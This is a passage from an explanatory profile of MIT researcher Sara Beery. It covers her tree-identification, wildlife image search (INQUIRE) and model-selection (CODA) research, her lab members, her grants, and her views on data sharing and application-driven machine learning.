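Some errors remain because coordinates can be off by about 3 meters, a parked van may hide the trunk, and an unlabeled tree in someone's yard may be in the same picture. The team accepted these errors because collecting new labels by hand would have produced a far smaller dataset.

Their main measure was average recall. For each genus, they calculated the share of its trees that the model identified correctly, then averaged across genera, so that rare genera counted as much as common ones. The table gives the average across cities for models trained on the full dataset.

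| Images the model used | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Aerial only | 18.70% |
| One street-level image | 46.13% |
| Up to three street-level images | 49.00% |
| Street-level and aerial | 49.23% |
| Street-level and aerial, weighted separately by region | 49.96% |

The aerial images added little. The combined model learned how much weight to give each view for each genus, and it used the aerial view only for genera with about 400 or more training examples.

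Accuracy was much higher than average recall because common trees dominate the accuracy figure. In Los Angeles, the best model named 76% of trees correctly, but its average recall was only 33%. Across all 23 cities, including three left out of training, accuracy ranged from 34% in Kitchener, Ontario, to 94% in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. In every city, recall was zero for the rare genera, the 165 out of 344 with fewer than 100 examples. Long-tailed data was therefore at least as serious a problem here as it had been with wildlife.

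To see how well models work in unfamiliar cities, Beery and colleagues trained a model on each city and tested it on every other one. Performance fell more for some pairs of cities than others. Models trained in Seattle, Vancouver or nearby Surrey tended to work well in the other two, but results were worse between cities with different mixes of trees. One reason is that a model cannot identify a genus missing from its training data. But even when the team counted only genera that were common in both cities, recall fell as the tree mixes became less similar. The same kind of tree can look different elsewhere because of the weather, the soil or the background. For example, a tree in Edmonton is more likely to be bare in its photo than one in Los Angeles.

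Compared with training on a single city, training on its whole region raised average recall by about 18 points, and training on all regions raised it by about 21. Performance also improved in the three cities whose trees the team had kept out of the training data. Most of the gain came from adding data from the same region, which suggests that a city without a tree census could get fairly good results from a model trained on its neighbors.

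Such a city would still need a way to find its trees, because Auto Arborist uses coordinates from an existing census and tests only whether a model can identify the kind of tree at a known location. Beery and colleagues left finding and mapping the trees to future work, and they wanted people to check the results before any city based policy on them.

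## The MIT appointment, research group and public views on AI

Beery joined MIT in 2023 as the Homer A. Burnell Career Development Assistant Professor, a position that runs to 2030 according to her CV. MIT EECS's profile page, *Sara Beery*, still lists that title. She belongs to the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making, part of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). Her research group is in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and she is also a principal investigator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. In her first academic year she helped teach a deep learning course with 180 students and a computer vision course with 580.

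Beery told Bender that she chose MIT because its college of computing wanted to work on problems facing the planet and took collaboration between disciplines seriously. But in *AI for Conservation and Community Building*, a 2024 interview with MIT, she pointed out that the university has no departments of forestry, fisheries or community ecology, so its researchers have to find experts in those fields elsewhere.

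### The Beery Lab

Five PhD students started with Beery in September 2023: Justin Kay, Julia Chae, Timm Haucke, Edward Vendrow and Neha Hulkund. By November 2026, Beery Lab's *People* page listed seven PhD students and six postdocs. All six postdocs had arrived that year, according to the lab's *News* page.

Four of the first five students are still in the group. Kay works on making computer vision easier to use in science and decision-making, and Chae studies whether artificial images can improve models of the real world. Haucke reconstructs natural scenes in 3D to better estimate how many animals live in an area. Hulkund studies how to balance a model's performance against efficiency, privacy and robustness. Of the three who joined later, Rupa Kurinchi-Vendhan works with satellite and aerial images, Elena Sierra studies the limits of large ecological models, and Antoine Salaün is building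 elephant re-identification models that experts can inspect and edit.

Among the group's postdocs, Jonathan Sauder maps underwater habitats, Josh Veitch-Michaelis works on aerial wildlife surveys, and Sam Lapp is trying to identify individual birds by their songs and calls. Shubhi Sharma wants to make deep learning models more biologically realistic. Burak Ekim builds tools to diagnose domain shift, and Shir Bar studies how to make better use of experts' time when building datasets of rare events. Lapp is also a fellow at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Veitch-Michaelis is visiting from a group at the University of Florida.

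Vendrow, the fifth of the original students, went to OpenAI. Among the former visitors and postdocs, Lauren Gillespie is now an assistant professor at the University of Michigan, and Lukas Picek is a principal investigator at the University of West Bohemia. Kai Van Brunt, who did research in the lab both as an undergraduate and after graduating, went to the Earth Species Project.

### INQUIRE

A photo uploaded to iNaturalist to record a hummingbird may also show which flower the bird was feeding on. Beery calls the recovery of such unplanned information "data bycatch". Photos that contain it are hard to find because iNaturalist's labels give the species and little else. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI models can find wildlife photos from a written description. Beery supervised the project with Oisin Mac Aodha and Grant Van Horn, colleagues from her Caltech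 years.

INQUIRE is a benchmark, and its paper introduces no new model, although NPR's *How AI is transforming conservation science* (2025) describes it as a new AI tool "trained on millions of wildlife photos". The mix-up is understandable because Beery's group is also building a search system with iNaturalist. Woods gives an example in *Technology-Based Approaches to Conservation and Sustainability with Assistant Professor Sara Beery* of a scientist asking that system for jellyfish of a certain species washed up on beaches.

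The benchmark has 250 queries, such as "Alligator lizards mating", and five million photos of 10,000 species. The queries came from interviews with ornithologists, marine biologists and other experts, and from the ecological literature. The team couldn't check every photo against every query, but for one about alligator lizards, they could limit the search to photos with that species label. When species labels didn't help, they had an existing model rank the photos and worked down the list until at least 100 in a row were irrelevant. They labeled 194,334 images, and 32,696 matched their query.

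If the ranking model put a matching photo very far down the list, the photo would have no label, and a better model would get no credit for finding it. The team tried to limit this problem by dropping any query they could not label thoroughly.

Most of the models they tested were of a type called CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists. A computer can process all five million photos in advance, which makes each search very fast. Larger models that examine a photo and a question together are too slow for this, so the team used them only to re-sort the top results. They asked the larger model whether each photo showed the thing in the query. If y and n are the model's raw scores for answering "Yes" and "No", the photo's score is:

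s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

For example, a photo with y = 2 and n = 0 scores 0.88 and ranks above a photo that scores 0.6. The table reports mAP@50, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when matching photos appear nearer the top of a model's first 50 results.

| Search method | mAP@50 |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP, trained mainly on species names and images | 5.0 |
| OpenAI's general CLIP model of the same size | 10.4 |
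| Large CLIP model used for the first ranking | 33.3 |
| Best single model (SigLIP) | 34.2 |
| First ranking, with GPT-4o re-sorting the top 100 | 43.7 |
| First ranking, with a perfect re-sorting of the top 100 | 65.6 |

Even perfect re-sorting would have scored only 65.6, because the first model had left many matching photos out of its top 100. GPT-4o's re-sorting scored 22 points lower than that, so both steps could be improved.

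BioCLIP's low score shows a drawback of specializing. In a separate test of re-sorting alone, it was slightly better than GPT-4o on queries about species but did badly on those about behavior, appearance and setting. Models also had trouble with scientific terms. For the query "Axanthism in a green frog", a model may put ordinary green frogs first, although axanthism is a mutation that makes the frog look blue. GPT-4o scored 53.3 on queries with such terms and 60.4 on the rest. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

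### Choosing a model with few labels

Someone with a new set of wildlife photos now has many ready-made models to choose from, but the model that works best in one forest may not work best in another. The usual solution is to label a large sample of the photos and test every model on it. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method that needs far fewer labels because a person labels only the images that best distinguish the models.

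CODA first has every model classify every image and treats the most popular answer for each image as a provisional label. It then uses these labels to estimate a confusion matrix for each model, which is a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category. For example, a model might label 10% of bobcats as coyotes. Because these rates are estimates, CODA keeps a range of plausible values for each rate and uses them to calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate.

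Next, it works out which image would be the most useful to label:

Gain(x) = H(P) − Σ꜀ π(c | x) H(P꜀)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. π(c | x) is the estimated probability that image x belongs to category c, and P꜀ is what P would become if a person labeled x as c. The person labels the image whose expected gain is highest, CODA updates the confusion matrices, and the process repeats.

Suppose two models are equally likely to be the best, so the entropy is 1 bit. If both classify a photo as a coyote, labeling it will reveal little about which model is better. A photo that one model classifies as a coyote and the other as a bobcat is more useful, because its label will favor one of them. If either label would shift the odds to 80–20, the entropy would drop to 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28 bits, so CODA would select this photo for labeling first.

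Kay and his co-authors tested CODA on 26 tasks with images or text, using more than 3,500 models. After each of the first 100 labels, they measured how far the accuracy of CODA's chosen model was below that of the best model, then added up the gaps. CODA did better than all five competing methods on 18 tasks. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. On iWildCam, Beery's camera-trap benchmark, its choice was on average 2.0 points behind the best model, compared with 2.9 for labeling photos at random. The other four methods did worse than random labeling on that benchmark.

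CODA failed badly on two tasks. Its total shortfall was 6.1 times that of random labeling on CoLA, a language test, and 2.3 times on CivilComments, a test of spotting toxic comments. In both, one category is much more common than the other, but CODA assumed a more even balance. On CoLA it ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer every time. Kay and colleagues call these cases exceptional because CODA handled other uneven data, including iWildCam. But a user with unlabeled images may not know how uneven the categories are.

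CODA also compares models by overall accuracy. The most accurate model on CivilComments was right 98% of the time on the common category and only 54% on the rare one. A biologist looking for a rare animal might well prefer a less accurate model that misses fewer of them. Kay and his co-authors leave other measures of success to future work.

### Salmon and damaged images

Domain shift is also a problem in the lab's work on salmon. A $150,000 MIT grant from 2023 supports automated counting of migrating salmon in the Pacific Northwest, and the group has worked with sonar video of the fish. To adapt a model to a new river, Beery and her colleagues use methods that learn from unlabeled data from that river. They have released these methods as open-source software. But researchers usually still need some labeled data to choose between versions of an adapted model, which is one reason Kay worked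 on CODA.

*Seeing Through the PRISM* (Kurinchi-Vendhan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) deals with images that have several kinds of damage at once, such as haze, blur and noise. The system, PRISM, can remove all of it together, or an expert can tell it in ordinary words what to remove. The choice matters because cleaning up an image can also destroy information. In a microscopy test, removing noise cut the error in brightness measurements from 0.062 to 0.024, but sharpening the image as well raised it to 0.029. Sharpening did help with outlining structures in the image, so the best treatment depended on what the scientist wanted to measure.

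### Connecting ecologists and computer scientists

Beery started a Slack channel called AI for Conservation in fall 2019. People working on both AI and conservation were often isolated at their own institutions, and she kept learning about opportunities too late to use them. The channel had about 600 members when Mongabay published *Boosting human and machine expertise with conservation tech* in 2021, and Woods later put the number at close to 3,000. When Beery began her PhD, some researchers told her that animals were too niche and that she should work on self-driving cars or robots. She told Woods that she now comes across people she has never met who are working on problems she helped define.

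She also founded a course that teaches ecologists to build their own computer vision systems. It began at Caltech in 2022 as a three-week summer school for about 20 senior graduate students and postdocs. According to Beery's website, each brought data from their research, which the instructors had helped them label before they arrived, and got $2,500 in cloud computing credits. The course has since moved to the Smithsonian Conservation Biology Institute and the Smithsonian-Mason School of Conservation, where it ran in January 2026. Applications for 2027 opened in May.

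Beery is a co-principal investigator of the AI and Biodiversity Change center, led by Ohio State University. It brings together six universities in the United States and Canada and more than 50 partners elsewhere. One of its projects is a study of 222 species of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles that breed within 800 km of the US-Canada border. The researchers want to detect early signs that species are moving north and learn how habitat changes affect the shift. Beery's lab leads the center's development of new machine learning methods.

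According to MIT CSAIL, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded about $5 million to the center's American universities, and Canada's research council awarded about $3.75 million to the Canadian ones. Beery's CV gives the total as $10 million.

### Grants and honors

Beery won a CAREER grant, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to faculty early in their careers. According to NSF's award record, the grant is worth an estimated $600,000 and runs from June 2025 to May 2030. It funds work on identifying rare, similar-looking and previously unseen species, and on adapting models to new places. Her other grants include $360,000 from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2023 to monitor rainforest trees and about $243,000 from a joint MIT-IBM program in 2024.

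She also became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2024. Her project builds on the same idea as INQUIRE. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Sara Beery* page, she is developing AI agents that help experts extract information from collections such as iNaturalist, and new ways to test these agents. Also in 2024, she spoke at the United Nations' World Wildlife Day and gave a keynote at a US-China science symposium organized by the US National Academies.

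### Views on policy, data and human expertise

In 2021 Beery told Mongabay that governments were still working out when to trust AI in policy decisions. She favored "rigorous standards for continual AI verification and validation" for any model used in conservation policy. The checks need to be continual because domain shift can make a model less accurate over time. She did not say who should run them or how often.

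A review she led with Elijah Cole, *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (2021), makes a related point about models that predict where species live. It argues that because governments base policy on the results, people need to be able to understand how a model reached them.

The review also asks computer scientists to be patient with ecologists who don't share their data. Collecting and labeling it can take years, so it is reasonable for them to want to publish several papers first. The review suggests that giving data collectors proper credit could encourage sharing. By 2024 Beery was raising broader questions, including who owns the data, who has the right to control it, and whether sharing it benefits the people who will use the system. She had already studied the risk that public photos could help poachers. These concerns are in tension with her research,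 which depends on shared data. She has not rejected sharing, but a preprint she wrote with Hulkund and others argues that data-sharing policies must influence what machine learning researchers choose to work on.

Beery calls human-in-the-loop systems "participatory AI", and her main example is still elephant identification in Kenya. The newer version she described to Bender in 2024 compares the elephants' faces and ear veins as well as the outlines of their ears. She hopes that faster monitoring will eventually give people enough warning of ecological trouble to act before a collapse like that of Alaska's snow crab fishery.

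She is less confident that the market will get such tools to the people who need them. Universities often turn research into products through startups, but conservation groups rarely offer much profit. She has suggested setting up hubs, possibly with money from governments or foundations, to turn research into public-interest technology. In her 2024 MIT interview she proposed hiring software engineers and data scientists for this work.

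### The case for application-driven research

Beery's most detailed argument about how AI research should change is in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik et al., 2024), a paper she wrote with ten other researchers. It contrasts methods-driven research, in which people design general algorithms and compare them on a few standard benchmarks, with application-driven research. In the latter, researchers start from a real problem and work with the people who have it to decide what data to use and what counts as success. For example, an ecologist who uses a model's results to estimate a population may need to know how uncertain each identification is, which an accuracy score won't show.

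The paper argues that the field undervalues the alternative to methods-driven work when it reviews papers, hires researchers and teaches students, though it does not call for an end to methods-driven work. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when those have little to do with the problem. Hiring committees count papers, which disadvantages people who spent a year collecting data. Students get tidy datasets and learn to aim for the top of a leaderboard.

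The most serious objection is that a method built for one problem may be of little use for any other, so it belongs in an ecology or medical journal rather than at a machine learning conference. Rolnick and colleagues accept this for some papers, and say that a paper at such a conference must matter to machine learning as well as to the application. But they think reviewers raise the objection far too readily and dismiss whole fields, such as agriculture or health care, as niche. They also argue that real problems may have more in common with each other than with artificial benchmarks. Fourier neural operators, developed for equations of fluid flow, also proved useful for climate data and for predicting the properties of materials. The iNaturalist benchmark came from a biodiversity problem and is now a popular test of learning from long-tailed data.

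The paper's examples are selected successes. They show that application-driven work can spread to other fields, but not how often it does or whether it does so more often than methods-driven work. The argument that reviewers should judge application-driven papers on their merits holds either way.

The paper also mostly leaves open who should choose the applications and decide what counts as a solution, and it acknowledges that some uses of machine learning harm society. In her own lab, Beery lets users' interests influence which projects she prioritizes. She said in the MIT interview that it makes little sense to build a tool you think someone wants, and more sense "to build a tool someone has asked for".
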